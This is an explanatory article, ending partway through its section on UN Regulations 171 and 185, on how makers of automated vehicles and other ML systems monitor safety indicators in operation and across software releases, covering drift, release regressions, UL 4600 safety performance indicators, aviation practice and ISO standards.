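# Continuous monitoring of AI systems in safety standards: safety indicators in operation and across software releases

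## What safety indicators measure and how a new release can make a system worse

Continuous safety monitoring measures, for as long as a system is in use, whether it is still as safe as its makers and regulators judged it to be when they approved it. Engineers do this for aircraft and medical devices, and increasingly for products that contain trained models, which are software that learns its behaviour from examples instead of following rules that a programmer wrote. For example, a vehicle's pedestrian detector learns from a large collection of recorded images, and nobody can tell from the code how it will respond to a scene unlike any of them.

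Before approval, the maker tests the detector on recorded and staged encounters, but these are only a sample of what happens on the road. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (Naveed, Barnett and colleagues, 2025), a review of 136 publications, gives this as a basic reason to keep measuring after release, since no test campaign can cover every situation a learned system will meet. Even a perfect test result would apply only to one version of the software under the conditions at the time, and both the software and the conditions can change.

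Engineers use the term drift when the world changes but the software does not. Naveed and colleagues distinguish data drift, in which the inputs become less like the training data, from concept drift, in which the relation between input and correct output changes. Data drift occurs if electric scooters arrive in a city and the cameras start to record people standing upright while moving at 20 kilometres an hour. Concept drift occurs if the city then gives right of way to anyone waiting at the kerb, so that an image that used to mean "drive on" now means "stop". Both are hard to detect from inside the system because the correct answers are often missing in operation. Nobody has checked, for example, whether the shape at the kerb was a person. Operators therefore watch for shifts in the inputs and outputs as a stand-in for accuracy.

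A new release changes the system itself. A release is one identified version of the software, including any trained model. Makers ship releases to improve the system, but sometimes performance drops instead, which software engineers call a regression (unrelated to the statistical method of the same name). A regression can affect everything the system does or only its performance in one kind of situation.

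Drift and regression can look the same in the data. Suppose vehicles miss more pedestrians in November, a week after a new release and as the evenings get darker. The maker can run the old and new releases on different vehicles in the same streets, or feed the same recordings to both. If the old release also does worse in November than it did in September, conditions on the streets have changed.

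### A better average and a worse danger

An invented example shows how a regression can go unnoticed. A manufacturer tests its pedestrian detector on 100,000 encounters. In 1,000 of them, a child steps out from between parked cars at dusk; the other 99,000 are ordinary. The manufacturer then retrains the detector on a large batch of new footage, nearly all of it recorded in daylight.

| Situation | Encounters | Old release misses | New release misses |
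|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 99,000 | 1,980 (2.0%) | 990 (1.0%) |
| Child at dusk | 1,000 | 20 (2.0%) | 60 (6.0%) |
| All | 100,000 | 2,000 (2.0%) | 1,050 (1.05%) |

Total misses have almost halved, but the detector now fails on the children three times as often as before. This can happen because training reduces the average error, and a situation that makes up one per cent of the data has little effect on that average.

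The misses also differ in how often they lead to a collision. Suppose one ordinary miss in 10,000 does, because the vehicle usually detects the person a moment later, compared with one dusk miss in 100. The old release would then cause about 0.4 collisions per 100,000 encounters and the new one about 0.7. The "improved" release would therefore be roughly 75% worse on collisions, the measure that matters most.

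On test sets, a new model can get items wrong that the old model got right, even when overall accuracy stays the same or improves. *Positive-Congruent Training* (Yan, Xiong and colleagues, 2020) calls such an error a "negative flip". The paper compares two copies of the same image classifier, trained on the same data from different random starting values. Both scored 78.3%, yet they differed on 10.4% of the test images. If those differences split evenly, replacing one copy with the other would turn about 5% of all answers from right to wrong without changing the accuracy figure. Replacing AlexNet, an early image network, with the far more accurate ResNet-152 still produced 3% negative flips. Penalising the new model for departing from the old one, with extra weight on images the old one had right, reduced negative flips but did not eliminate them. In one experiment they fell from 6.44% to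 2.35% with almost no change in overall error. Adding new categories makes flips especially likely, according to *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* (2025), which is a problem for a maker that wants to add scooters to the categories its detector recognises.

Updated language models can also fail problems that earlier versions solved, even when their average accuracy improves. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (Sheng and Lu, 2026) examined five updates within families of small open-weight models. Average accuracy rose by 4 to 20 percentage points, but on one set of programming problems, the newer versions failed 17 to 40 problems that their predecessors had solved, out of 121 to 296 depending on the update. The study also looked for a warning sign that takes little compute to check at the moment of use, such as low confidence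 in the new model, and found none that worked across all tasks and updates. It tested no closed models because its signals require access to a model's internals, so how often the strongest current systems fail in this way after an update remains an open question.

All of these studies count every flip equally. But whether a newly wrong answer endangers anyone depends on where it occurs, so safety monitoring has to start from claims about harm.

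### Indicators, thresholds and the argument behind them

A key performance indicator (KPI) is any regularly measured number that people use to judge how well a system works. It may have nothing to do with safety. In *A More Precise Definition for ANSI/UL 4600 Safety Performance Indicators (SPIs)* (2021), Philip Koopman, a safety engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, and his co-author Aaron Kane give the example of smooth cornering, which passengers value but which may or may not be related to crashes.

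A safety performance indicator (SPI) is a measured quantity with a threshold, tied to a claim in the vehicle's safety case, so that crossing the threshold shows the claim to be false. The safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is safe enough for a given use in a given environment. *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators* (Ratiu, Rohlinger and colleagues, 2024) describes it as a tree. The top claim might be that the vehicle is safe enough to carry passengers in a particular city. Smaller claims support it, such as the claim that the vehicle detects pedestrians early enough to stop, and test results and analyses are at the bottom. People get hurt when a claim at the top fails. Claims lower down fail more often but with less serious consequences, because other safeguards usually catch the error.

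A threshold defines which values of an indicator are acceptable. According to Koopman and Kane, whether one camera can acceptably miss 1% of pedestrians depends on what the other sensors catch and where the vehicle drives. A manufacturer might therefore set the limit for the combined system, for example at one missed pedestrian in 10,000, and attach that limit to the claim about stopping in time. Staying under the limit does not prove the claim because, as Ratiu and colleagues point out, a claim can fail in ways that its indicator does not capture. They also note that a large safety case contains more claims than it is feasible to monitor with indicators.

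Indicators also differ in how early they reveal a problem. A lagging indicator measures harm that has already happened, such as collisions with pedestrians. A leading indicator measures precursors to harm, such as near misses or pedestrians that one camera missed but another sensor detected. Precursors are frequent, so they show up sooner, but someone must show that they predict collisions. Counting collisions requires no such evidence, but collisions happen too late and too seldom to serve as a warning. The *Safety Management Manual (SMM)* of the UN's International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) warns that an organisation with one accident in a year, or none, may gain false confidence while it is close to disaster.

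(The vocabulary is not uniform. For ICAO, leading indicators measure the work that goes into safety, such as the share of staff who finished their training on time, and precursor events count as a type of lagging indicator. Engineers of automated vehicles usually count the precursors as leading.)

Counts of events mean little without exposure, the amount of use over which the events occurred. The aviation handbook gives the example of an air traffic control unit that records three altitude violations in July and six in August, when traffic was twice as heavy. ICAO concludes that the rate went down. It was in fact unchanged, but either way the higher count does not show that safety got worse. For the pedestrian detector, the obvious measure of exposure is miles driven. The number of pedestrians encountered would be better, since the detector has many more chances to fail in a mile past a school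 at closing time than in a mile of empty ring road. For rare events, a maker needs a very large number of miles to tell whether two rates differ by more than chance.

### The monitoring loop

Ratiu and colleagues, several of whom work in the Volkswagen group, describe monitoring with safety indicators as a cycle of definition, collection, analysis and response.

The maker first goes through the safety case and decides which claims to monitor and which numbers to use. For the detector, counting missed pedestrians by light conditions and by whether something hid the person would be better than using whatever the vehicles already record, because the hypothetical regression above only shows up when dusk is counted separately. ICAO acknowledges that most organisations start with the data they already have.

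Every data record has to identify the software release that produced it. UL 4600, a safety standard for autonomous products, requires this link between indicator data and software configuration. Without it, a pooled rate can hide a problem in one release. With the numbers from the table, a fleet split evenly between the old and new releases has a pooled miss rate of 4% for children at dusk, which matches neither release and hides the 6% rate of one of them.

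Next, the maker compares the indicator values with a fixed threshold to detect a system that is no longer good enough, whatever the reason. It also compares them with the values from the earlier release, because a system can become worse while staying within the limit, and this decline is often the earliest sign of trouble. A maker that uses only the threshold can lose its safety margin one release at a time without triggering an alarm.

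When a comparison comes out badly, engineers look for the cause, which may be the trained model, a dirty sensor, an out-of-date map, or a change in the streets. They can act before they find it. Ratiu and colleagues list responses that range from lowering speeds or closing part of the operating area to grounding the whole fleet, followed by changes to the software or its training data. The maker can also roll back to the previous release if it is still fit for use. How quickly the maker must act depends on the increase in risk and the size of the fleet, because a thousand vehicles encounter a rare situation a thousand times as often as one.

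Last, the maker updates the safety case. A crossed threshold means that the safety case contained a false claim, and repairing the software does not correct that claim. *I came, I saw, I certified* (2024) argues more generally that a conventional safety case suits the time before deployment and may become incorrect or obsolete in operation. The repair is also a new release that may introduce a regression, so the cycle starts again. To check whether the cycle works, Ratiu and colleagues propose indicators that monitor the other indicators. One of them tracks losses that occurred without warning from any lower-level indicator.

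In October 2021, Tesla released a faulty software update, found the fault and issued a correction in about two days, according to *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 21V-846* (2021), its filing with the US road-safety regulator, NHTSA. Late on a Saturday, Tesla sent the firmware release to drivers who had early access to its "Full Self-Driving" beta software. By the next morning, owners were reporting false collision warnings and cars that braked for no reason. Within hours, Tesla cancelled the release on cars that had not yet installed it. On affected cars, it switched off the collision warnings and automatic emergency braking, restored an earlier version, or did both. Engineers reproduced the fault that evening. The release had disrupted communication between two on-board chips when a car woke from a low-power mode. The neural networks that process video then ran irregularly and produced wrong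 velocities for nearby vehicles. Tesla sent out a corrected release on Monday morning, and by 12 November all 11,728 cars had it or a later one. Tesla knew of no crashes or injuries.

The episode is encouraging about how fast a maker can respond, but less so about how faults are detected. Customers exposed this fault in 39 reports, and they noticed it because the car chimed and braked while they were driving. A regression in the other direction, in which the car becomes slower to detect a child at dusk, gives the driver no such signal, and owners cannot report a pedestrian whom neither they nor the car noticed. Tesla's first response also had a drawback, because cars with emergency braking switched off lacked that safety function until the repair arrived.

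### Monitoring one machine and monitoring the fleet

Unlike the loop just described, an on-board monitor runs inside a single vehicle, checks its behaviour from moment to moment, and intervenes. In one design, which Koopman described in a 2017 keynote reproduced on his blog, engineers define "safety envelopes", boundaries around the states in which the vehicle may operate. The vehicle drives with full autonomy inside a safe envelope, but must carry out a failsafe action, such as pulling over, in an unsafe one. This design is attractive because checking whether behaviour is safe may be easier than building a driving system that is always right. The idea also appears in SAE J3016, the standard that defines the levels of driving automation. *Coordinating Stakeholders in the Consideration of Performance Indicators and Respective Interface Requirements* (2026) identifies that standard as the source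 of the need to evaluate a vehicle's behaviour continuously and prepare countermeasures.

Suppose a vehicle's laser scanner reports an obstacle where its camera detects nothing, and the on-board monitor stops the vehicle. This may have saved a life, but the monitor cannot determine whether such disagreements have doubled since the last release, because that takes records from many vehicles over many weeks. Koopman and Kane make the same point about allowed incident rates. If a safety case allows one incident of some type per 100 million kilometres and a vehicle has such an incident, data from that vehicle alone cannot show whether it was the one allowed or part of a trend. Only the fleet's history can show that, and often only in retrospect.

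The two kinds of monitoring inform each other. Each unexpected failsafe stop adds to the fleet data, and a rise in the rate of these stops is a useful leading indicator. But an on-board monitor that relies on the same cameras and detector as the driving system shares their blind spots, so the number of stops can fall because the vehicle is driving better or because it is detecting less of its surroundings.

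### Aviation and the older safety standards

Managing safety by indicators is a practice that comes largely from aviation. In February 2013, ICAO first adopted a separate annex on safety management to the international aviation convention, combining provisions from several older annexes. ICAO's Council adopted the latest amendment in June 2025, to apply from 26 November 2026 (ICAO, *Adoption of Amendment 2 to Annex 19*, 2025). Under the amended text, airlines, aircraft manufacturers, air traffic services and others must measure and monitor their safety performance and identify changes that may affect risk. The handbook includes an example that resembles a comparison between software releases. An airport redesigns its ramp markings, then counts vehicle collisions per movement to find out whether the new markings work, "assuming nothing else has changed".

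Aviation defines its safety indicators more loosely than the automated vehicle industry does. ICAO's amended annex defines a safety performance indicator as a metric for measuring and monitoring safety performance, including progress towards a safety objective. The definition includes neither a threshold nor a claim in a safety case. Organisations may set trigger levels that give early warning, but ICAO does not require one for each indicator. This looser approach suits an industry in which people manage risk through procedures, training and maintenance, and in which a software release does not replace the pilot overnight.

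The other predecessor is functional safety, the discipline of keeping faults in electrical and electronic systems from causing harm. Its main standard for road vehicles, ISO 26262, dates from a time when development was nearly finished after production, as *Challenges of engineering safe and secure highly automated vehicles* (2021) puts it. As *The Rise of the Software-Defined Vehicle* (2026) describes, the standard therefore assumes fixed functions certified when the car is built, and it has no procedure for recertifying the safety claims after a later over-the-air update that alters how the car brakes or steers. UN Regulation No. 156 closes part of that gap by requiring manufacturers to run a management system for software updates.

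## UL 4600 and the ISO road-vehicle standards: indicators tied to safety claims

UL 4600 requires the maker to keep testing the safety argument against data from vehicles in use, because the argument may contain mistakes, whereas ISO 26262 treats the argument as finished when the car is finished. Underwriters Laboratories (2020) published UL 4600, its first standard for autonomous vehicles, in April 2020. The third edition, which is still current, added trucks in March 2023, according to UL Standards & Engagement's *Autonomous Trucking Incorporated Into Third Edition of UL 4600* (2023). According to the scope statement in UL's *Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2023), the standard covers only vehicles that drive without human supervision, so it excludes driver-assistance systems that depend on an attentive driver.

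UL 4600 is voluntary. According to UL Standards & Engagement's *Autonomous Vehicles*, the United States has no mandatory federal rules specifically for autonomous vehicles. A company that adopts the standard also decides much of what conformity means, because a vehicle counts as safe if its remaining risk is acceptable as the safety case defines it. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) points out that the creator of the safety case therefore defines "safe" and then argues that the vehicle meets the definition. An assessor must check the safety case, but Koopman's *Frequently Asked Questions for the ANSI/UL 4600 safety standard* (2021) explains that the assessor must be independent but can work for the company, and mainly audits whether the safety case is complete and traceable. The company need not publish the safety case, so the public may never learn which thresholds it chose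 or when its vehicles crossed one. UN vehicle regulations, by contrast, require manufacturers to report some safety data to authorities.

### Metric, evidence, threshold, claim

UL 4600 originally described SPIs only as performance metrics related specifically to safety. Koopman and Kane found this so general that it tempted people to use the label for numbers with little bearing on safety. They proposed defining an SPI as a metric "supported by evidence" and a threshold, which are compared to decide whether a particular claim still holds. Ratiu and colleagues quote the same definition from the 2023 text of the standard.

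The metric can be almost any measured value, such as incidents per million kilometres, maintenance mistakes per thousand repairs, or the share of the code that the maker's tests run. Safety indicators are therefore a broader category here than in aviation, where they cover operations and safety management but not the technical design.

"Supported by evidence" means that the value is measured. If an engineer calculates that two computers will fail together once in a century, that figure is an assumption in the safety case, and an SPI could test it by counting how often the computers actually fail.

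The measured value is compared with a threshold, and the result is either true or false. The threshold may be a single number or a complicated test, such as whether the vehicle's state lies inside a safety envelope. Koopman and Kane call a false result an SPI violation.

Each safety performance indicator is tied to a claim and supports it for as long as the indicator is true. An indicator can stay true for years and then become false because the streets or the software changed.

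Any metric without a threshold or a claim remains a key performance indicator (KPI). Koopman and Kane accept KPIs as a way for a team to judge its progress towards a working product. But a team that mixes them with safety performance indicators (SPIs) can report improvement on dozens of numbers without noticing that one assumption in its safety case has failed. Koopman and Kane also write that, under UL 4600, anything missing from the safety case is by definition unrelated to safety. This makes the distinction clear, but it also means that a hazard nobody thought of has no claim and therefore no indicator of its own. The maker's best protection is to attach SPIs to the claims at the top of the safety case as well, since a count of collisions includes those with causes that nobody foresaw.

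### From a claim to a violation

A slide in Koopman's *Automated Vehicle Safety Update for 2021* (2021) shows a small part of a safety case. The main claim is that the system avoids pedestrians. The argument for it rests on three smaller claims: the system detects pedestrians, manoeuvres around those it detects, and stops if it cannot manoeuvre.

To monitor the claim about detection, the maker needs to know how many pedestrians the vehicle missed, which is difficult because a missed pedestrian leaves no record. In *Safety Performance Indicator (SPI) metrics* (2020), Koopman suggests using redundancy. If three different types of sensor vote on whether an object is there, the vehicle can behave safely when one of them is wrong, and the maker can count how often each sensor disagrees with the majority.

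Suppose the safety case claims that the camera misses no more than 1% of the pedestrians that the other two sensors detect. In October the fleet has 200,000 such encounters and the camera misses 1,600 pedestrians, or 0.8%, so the SPI is true. After a new release, the camera misses 2,600 out of 200,000 in November, or 1.3%, so the SPI and the claim are now false. Nobody has been hurt, because the other sensors outvoted the camera every time. But the maker had used the 1% figure to estimate how often two sensors would miss the same person, and that estimate is now too low.

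The voting method cannot detect a pedestrian that every sensor missed. In *Continuous Improvement of Driving Automation*, Selva Kumar (2024) encountered this limit when testing SPIs in a driving simulator, comparing the outputs of two driving systems on routes through six simulated towns. The indicators helped identify hazards such as driving too close to the vehicle ahead, but the method also raised false alarms and missed some hazards. In one scene, neither driving system detected a bicycle. Selva Kumar concluded that the perception software needed improvement and that the thresholds had to be tuned to each driving system.

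Thresholds for rare incidents raise a different difficulty. Suppose a fleet has its first incident within its first 20 million kilometres, under Koopman and Kane's budget of one incident per 100 million kilometres. The observed rate is then five times the budget, but if the true rate is on budget, the chance of at least one incident over that distance is about 18%, so this could easily be the one incident the budget allows. Three incidents in the same distance would be much stronger evidence that the rate exceeds the budget, because the chance of three or more at the budgeted rate is only about 0.1%. An SPI of this kind therefore has to specify both a number of incidents and the exposure over which to count them, and the rarer the incident, the more driving the comparison needs.

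Most SPIs can be measured without waiting for incidents. Koopman describes a vehicle with two redundant computers, in which the safety calculations assume one failure a year. If one computer fails every ten minutes, passengers may notice nothing all day because the other keeps working. But the failure rate is about 50,000 times what was assumed, and both computers will fail together much sooner than expected. Similarly, if a safety case assumes that a fail-safe works 99% of the time and it works only 90% of the time, ten times as many failures get past it.

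Koopman also recommends counting surprises, such as objects that the vehicle classifies with low confidence or that flicker between two classifications. A rise in surprises can mean that the system has become worse at dealing with unfamiliar things (regression) or that more unfamiliar things have appeared on the roads (drift). The count does not show which of these is happening, but it can reveal a problem before there is a collision.

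### What the clauses require

UL sells the text of the standard, but a voting draft from December 2019 is free and largely identical to the first edition, according to the archive record for *UL 4600 Voting Version December 2019*. Ratiu and colleagues summarize the clauses on SPIs in the 2023 text. Each clause has pitfalls to avoid and "prompt elements", which the standard grades from mandatory to recommended.

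UL 4600's main rules on safety performance indicators (SPIs) are in chapter 16. The maker must build SPIs into the safety case (clause 16.1.1) and define them (16.2.1 to 16.2.5). Clause 16.3.1 covers collecting data on violations and metrics, and 16.3.2 covers using SPI data to improve the vehicle. Under clause 16.3.3, the maker uses data from outside the SPIs to check and improve how well its indicators predict trouble.

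A note in the same chapter (16.2.2.6.2) rules out relying on lagging indicators alone. A maker that counts only collisions and injuries does not meet the standard, however low the counts. It also needs leading indicators, which predict harm, such as unexpected activations of a fail-safe. These predictions may be wrong, so Chapter 6 highly recommends comparing them with later lagging metrics and recalibrating the leading ones (6.5.1.3). For example, if near misses halve after a new release while collisions stay level, near misses may have been a poor predictor, or the release may have changed which events the vehicle records as near misses.

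The standard rarely specifies which metrics to use, though perception is a partial exception. *A Review of Testing Object-Based Environment Perception for Safe Automated Driving* (2021) found that the voting draft requires a claim of acceptable perception to include at least a false negative rate (real objects the system missed) and a false positive rate (detected objects that were not there). The draft does not prescribe how to run the tests or how low the rates must be.

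Two clauses outside chapter 16 matter most for comparing releases. The required link between SPI data and configuration comes from a note (9.1.4.6.3) under clause 9.1.4, which covers best practices in development. A configuration can include more than the software release. If half the fleet receives a new camera in the same month as a new release, engineers need to know about both changes to work out why the miss rate changed.

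Clause 14.6.2 requires the maker to mitigate the risks of software updates. As part of the safety impact analysis for each update, the maker must consider whether the SPIs need updating too (14.6.2.2). For example, if an SPI counts detections with a confidence below 0.6 and a new release computes confidence differently, the count may fall by half on the day of the update even though the vehicle detects pedestrians no better. To compare the two releases, the maker would have to run both on the same recordings and find the new confidence value that corresponds to the old 0.6.

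As Ratiu and colleagues summarise them, neither clause requires the maker to show that a new release does at least as well as its predecessor on every indicator. The safety case sets the required performance, and a release can meet it while performing worse than the previous one.

### The argument that indicators keep a safety case valid

UL 4600 requires SPIs but often doesn't state why they should work, so Ratiu and colleagues wrote out the reasoning as its own safety argument and then looked for weaknesses in it. The top claim is that the maker uses SPIs, within its safety management system, to keep the safety case valid throughout the product's life. This requires the maker to define enough suitable indicators, collect and analyse violations promptly, and respond well enough to prevent losses.

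A set of indicators is sufficient only if it meets three demanding conditions. Lagging indicators must capture every incident, loss and near miss at the level of the whole vehicle. Leading indicators must together predict losses early enough for the organisation to react. The indicators must also cover all the important parts of the safety case.

Ratiu and colleagues formulated eleven "challenge claims", each describing a way part of this argument could be wrong. The most basic is that too many claims may be false while their SPIs stay true. In the invented example of the retrained pedestrian detector, an SPI with a limit of 2% for all encounters would have stayed true at 1.05%, even though the detector was missing 6% of the children who stepped out at dusk. More indicators would help, but Ratiu and colleagues concede that no set may be sufficient in an open and changing environment.

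A correct warning can also come too late. Suppose a fault causes one collision per million kilometres and the fleet drives 500,000 kilometres a day. Engineers then have about two days, on average, to receive the violations, analyse them and restrict the fleet before the first collision. With a fleet a tenth the size, they would have about 20 days. Other challenge claims are that engineers may not find the cause of a violation quickly or precisely enough, and that restrictions on driving may not prevent losses.

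For brevity, Ratiu and colleagues challenged only the parts of the argument they considered most uncertain. They did not challenge the claim that the maker can collect SPI data dependably. This seems generous for learned perception. A detector that misses a child also fails to record the miss, so the quality of the data depends on the component the data are supposed to check.

Ratiu and colleagues propose eight "meta-SPIs", which monitor the performance of the ordinary SPIs, to check whether the challenge claims are true of a particular fleet.

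| Warning sign | What it means for the maker |
|---|---|
| A loss occurs without any violation lower in the safety case | The indicators gave no early warning |
| A higher-level SPI turns false while all the lower-level ones stay true | The lower levels need more indicators |
| An SPI turns false again before engineers have analysed the last violation | The safety team is overloaded and needs contingency measures at once |
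| Engineers find no conclusive cause for a violation | The vehicle needs better diagnostics |
| Lower-level violations continue, and correlations and extra data explain nothing | The analysis is missing changes in the system or gaps in the indicators |
| The same SPI turns false again after a fix | The fix did not work |
| Higher-level violations still come as a surprise after a revision of the indicators | The revised indicators predict poorly |
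| Violations continue after the maker has restricted driving | The fleet needs tighter restrictions and perhaps grounding |

The table is useful as a checklist, but Ratiu and colleagues present it as a starting point and had not yet validated it. Some rows are much more practical than others. The first can only be used after a loss, whereas the second can work with near misses. The third would probably be triggered often in a large fleet, so a maker would have to set thresholds for the meta-SPIs too, such as how many overlapping violations count as overload.

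Sources also disagree somewhat about how serious a violation is. *Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design* (2025) insists that a deployed vehicle should never have an invalid safety argument, and treats SPI violations as signs that the argument needs an update before unreasonable risk emerges. By Koopman and Kane's definition, a violation means a claim is already false. A manufacturer can satisfy both views for most of the safety case by building some margin into its claims. For example, if the vehicle remains acceptably safe until the camera misses 3% of pedestrians, a claim that it misses no more than 1% can prove false while there is still time to act. Margin is harder to provide near the top of the safety case, where a false claim may mean someone has been injured.

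### Measuring confidence in a claim

An indicator that can only be true or false discards a lot of information, such as whether the system has driven ten thousand uneventful kilometres or ten million. *CUBICS* (2026) describes this as a general weakness of monitoring during operation, where monitors typically report whether the system violated a constraint without quantifying confidence in the probability of failure.

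Herd, Heinemann and colleagues (2026), in *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments*, use SPI data to raise or lower confidence in a claim by degrees. Subjective logic is a form of reasoning about uncertain beliefs that distinguishes evidence against a claim from a lack of evidence. An "opinion" about a claim divides a total of 1 between belief *b*, disbelief *d* and uncertainty *u*. If *r* observations support the claim and *s* count against it, then

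$$b=\frac{r}{r+s+W}\qquad d=\frac{s}{r+s+W}\qquad u=\frac{W}{r+s+W}$$

*W* is usually 2 and determines how fast uncertainty shrinks as observations accumulate. With no observations at all, uncertainty is 1.

The example is a detector for traffic cones at motorway construction sites. In tests before deployment, it found 2,334 cones and missed 106, a detection rate of 95.66%. The formulas give a belief of 0.9558 in the claim about the detector's performance, a disbelief of 0.0434 and an uncertainty of only 0.0008. Herd and colleagues then added uncertainty by hand, because even a large test set may be a poor one.

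The detector ran in a driving simulator, where the true position of every cone is known. For each video frame, a monitor divides the number of missed cones by the number of cones within a set distance. A result of 0.5 or more counts as a violation. After every ten frames, the monitor uses the same formulas to calculate an opinion about the SPI. Ten frames without a violation give a belief of 0.83 and an uncertainty of 0.17. With three violations, belief is 0.58, disbelief is 0.25 and uncertainty is still 0.17.

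The method then updates the opinion about the claim, $\omega_c$, with the opinion about the SPI, $\omega_c^{SPI}$:

$$\omega_c'=\neg\,\omega_c^{SPI}\boxtimes\left(\omega_c\oplus\omega_c^{SPI}\right)$$

The operation in brackets, cumulative fusion, pools the old and new evidence, much like adding up the observations behind both opinions. The other operation, the "refuting challenger", is a penalty that moves part of the belief in the claim to disbelief and leaves uncertainty unchanged. The negation sign ¬ swaps belief and disbelief in the SPI, so the penalty grows with disbelief in the SPI.

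An invented case shows how strong the penalty can be. Suppose there are 95 observations for a claim and 5 against, so belief is 0.93. A window of ten frames then arrives with three violations. Pooling the evidence lowers belief only to 0.91. The simplest version of the penalty would then move a share of belief equal to the disbelief in the SPI, here a quarter, leaving 0.68. Belief would return to 0.93 after about 40 windows without a violation.

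Herd and colleagues intended this asymmetry. They argue that a violation calls for prompt action, while the absence of violations is only weak evidence of safety. A standard Bayesian update would treat a violation as one more observation, so a violation after a long clean record would barely change the result. A fleet operator could, for example, add human oversight once disbelief passes a set level, and wait for a minimum amount of evidence to avoid reacting to every brief fluctuation.

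In the simulations, the rule behaved as designed. In a scene where the cones' placement probably hid some of them, belief in the claim fell with belief in the SPI and then slowly recovered. On a stretch without violations, belief rose and uncertainty shrank. A short drive at night left more uncertainty because it produced too little evidence. The experiments did not test whether acting on a fall in belief prevents collisions, or whether it works better than a plain threshold.

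The example also shows how much depends on the way the SPI is defined. The test result behind the claim was a miss rate of about 4%, but a frame counts as a violation only if the detector misses at least half the cones. A detector that missed four out of ten cones in every frame would never trigger a violation, and belief in its performance would keep rising. Herd and colleagues acknowledge that thresholds may need extensive tuning. A frame without any cones also counts as a success, so an hour on an empty road would increase confidence in cone detection. A maker could fix this by counting only frames that contain cones, the same correction for exposure that any event rate needs.

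The penalty also fits poorly with a safety case that allows for occasional failures. Under the simple version of the rule above, even a low, constant rate of violations would eventually push belief towards zero, because each penalty removes a fixed share of the accumulated belief while each new window adds relatively less. For lagging indicators such as incident rates, Herd and colleagues suggest pooling the evidence at scheduled reviews without the immediate penalty, which would suit a limit of one incident per 100 million kilometres much better. They leave the details to future work. They also assume that successive windows are independent, although consecutive stretches of video often show nearly the same scene. On a real road, the true number of cones is also unknown, so the maker would have to use something like sensor voting instead.

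### ISO 21448 and ISO/PAS 8800 after release

ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), deals with hazards from "functional insufficiencies", meaning that the specification left something out or that the system does not perform well enough. For example, a detector can miss a child even though its hardware and software work as intended. ISO 26262 does not cover this case because nothing is faulty. ISO 21448 applies to emergency intervention systems and to driving automation from level 1 to level 5, so unlike UL 4600 it includes systems that a human driver supervises.

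ISO 21448 covers activities that maintain safety during operation, because development cannot uncover every hazardous situation. The public scope statement does not list these activities, and ISO sells the full text. In outline, the manufacturer has to observe its vehicles in the field, evaluate whether newly discovered problems create an unreasonable risk, and resolve those that do. A typical finding would be a new type of scooter that the detector fails to recognise. The 2022 edition is still in force. ISO began work on a draft of the second edition on 3 July 2026.

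ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), adds guidance for AI, mainly machine learning, in road vehicles. It is a "publicly available specification", which has less formal standing than a full ISO standard. Its contents list includes a clause on "Measures during operation", with headings on planning for continuous assurance, periodic re-evaluation of the safety argument, technical safety measures, prevention of misuse, and the collection of field data. The manufacturer then evaluates the risk found in the field and takes countermeasures, which may include retraining the model. The heading on retraining also lists re-validation, re-approval and re-deployment, so a retrained model has to be validated and approved again before it returns to the road. The free preview omits the detailed requirements, including any requirement to compare the new model with the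 old one.

The ISO document covers the effect that AI outside the vehicle can have on the vehicle's safety, and gives field monitoring as an example, but it does not cover the development of that AI. If a manufacturer uses a model on its servers to search fleet recordings for pedestrians its vehicles failed to detect, the document covers the danger that the model also overlooks them, but not how to build the model.

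| | UL 4600 | ISO 21448 | ISO/PAS 8800 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current edition | Third, 2023 | First, 2022 | First, 2024 |
| Subject | The whole safety case of a vehicle that drives unsupervised | Hazards from insufficient specification or performance | AI in series-production road vehicles |
| After release | SPIs with thresholds, each linked to a claim | Activities that maintain safety during operation | Field data, re-evaluation of the argument, retraining and re-approval |

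All three documents call for the maker to keep learning from vehicles in use. UL 4600 ties data to the safety argument most specifically, since a safety performance indicator (SPI) identifies in advance which claim fails if a number crosses its limit. ISO/PAS 8800 also has the maker re-evaluate its safety argument and includes guidance on metrics and thresholds, but the guidance is in the clause on deriving safety requirements during development. No heading in the clause on operation mentions SPIs. A maker could therefore collect field data and review its argument every year without having decided beforehand what result would prove the argument wrong.

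The standards also divide up hazards differently. ISO 26262 covers a computer that crashes too often, which ISO 21448 expressly excludes. UL 4600 puts both that failure and a detector that misses children in the same safety case, and Koopman describes the standard as an umbrella under which a company can use the ISO standards. A single safety case helps when missed pedestrians increase after a software update and engineers do not yet know whether the cause is the new model or a processor that drops every tenth image.

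ISO already lists ISO/PAS 8800 for revision and plans to replace it with a series of standards. It registered the vocabulary part as a new project on 7 October 2026. Another planned part will set out general requirements and a safety life cycle for AI that do not depend on a particular technology.

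## UN Regulations 171 and 185: what vehicle makers must monitor and report

UN vehicle regulations give makers less freedom than UL 4600, which lets them pick their own thresholds and does not require them to publish the results. In countries that apply the UN regulations, a maker needs a national authority's approval for each type of vehicle. Approval for automated functions now requires the maker to collect safety data from vehicles in use and report them, which is called in-service monitoring and reporting (ISMR). Regulation 171, on driver assistance, took effect in September 2024. Regulation 185, on vehicles that drive themselves, is due to take effect at the end of January 2027.

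### Crash reports under Regulation 171

The UN Economic Commission for Europe's *UN Regulation No 171* (2024) covers systems that steer, brake and accelerate for long periods while a human driver watches the road and remains responsible. Section 7 requires the maker to run a monitoring programme that provides, "to the extent feasible", evidence of how safely the system performs in use. The programme must also confirm what auditors found about the maker's safety management system, meaning its procedures for finding and controlling risks.

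The regulation defines an "occurrence" broadly, as any safety-related event involving a vehicle with such a system. But the duty to report promptly applies only to a "safety-critical occurrence", which is a collision while the system is on that either injures someone who then needs medical assistance or sets off an airbag or similar device. The system also counts as on in stand-by, when it is ready or waiting but not assisting. If a car brakes hard for no reason on a motorway but no collision follows, that is not a safety-critical occurrence.

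The maker must notify the approval authority "as soon as practical" of each safety-critical occurrence it learns of. The regulation sets no deadline in days, whereas the US regulator wants reports of the most severe crashes within five days, according to the Federal Register. The first notice can give little more than the place, time and type of accident.

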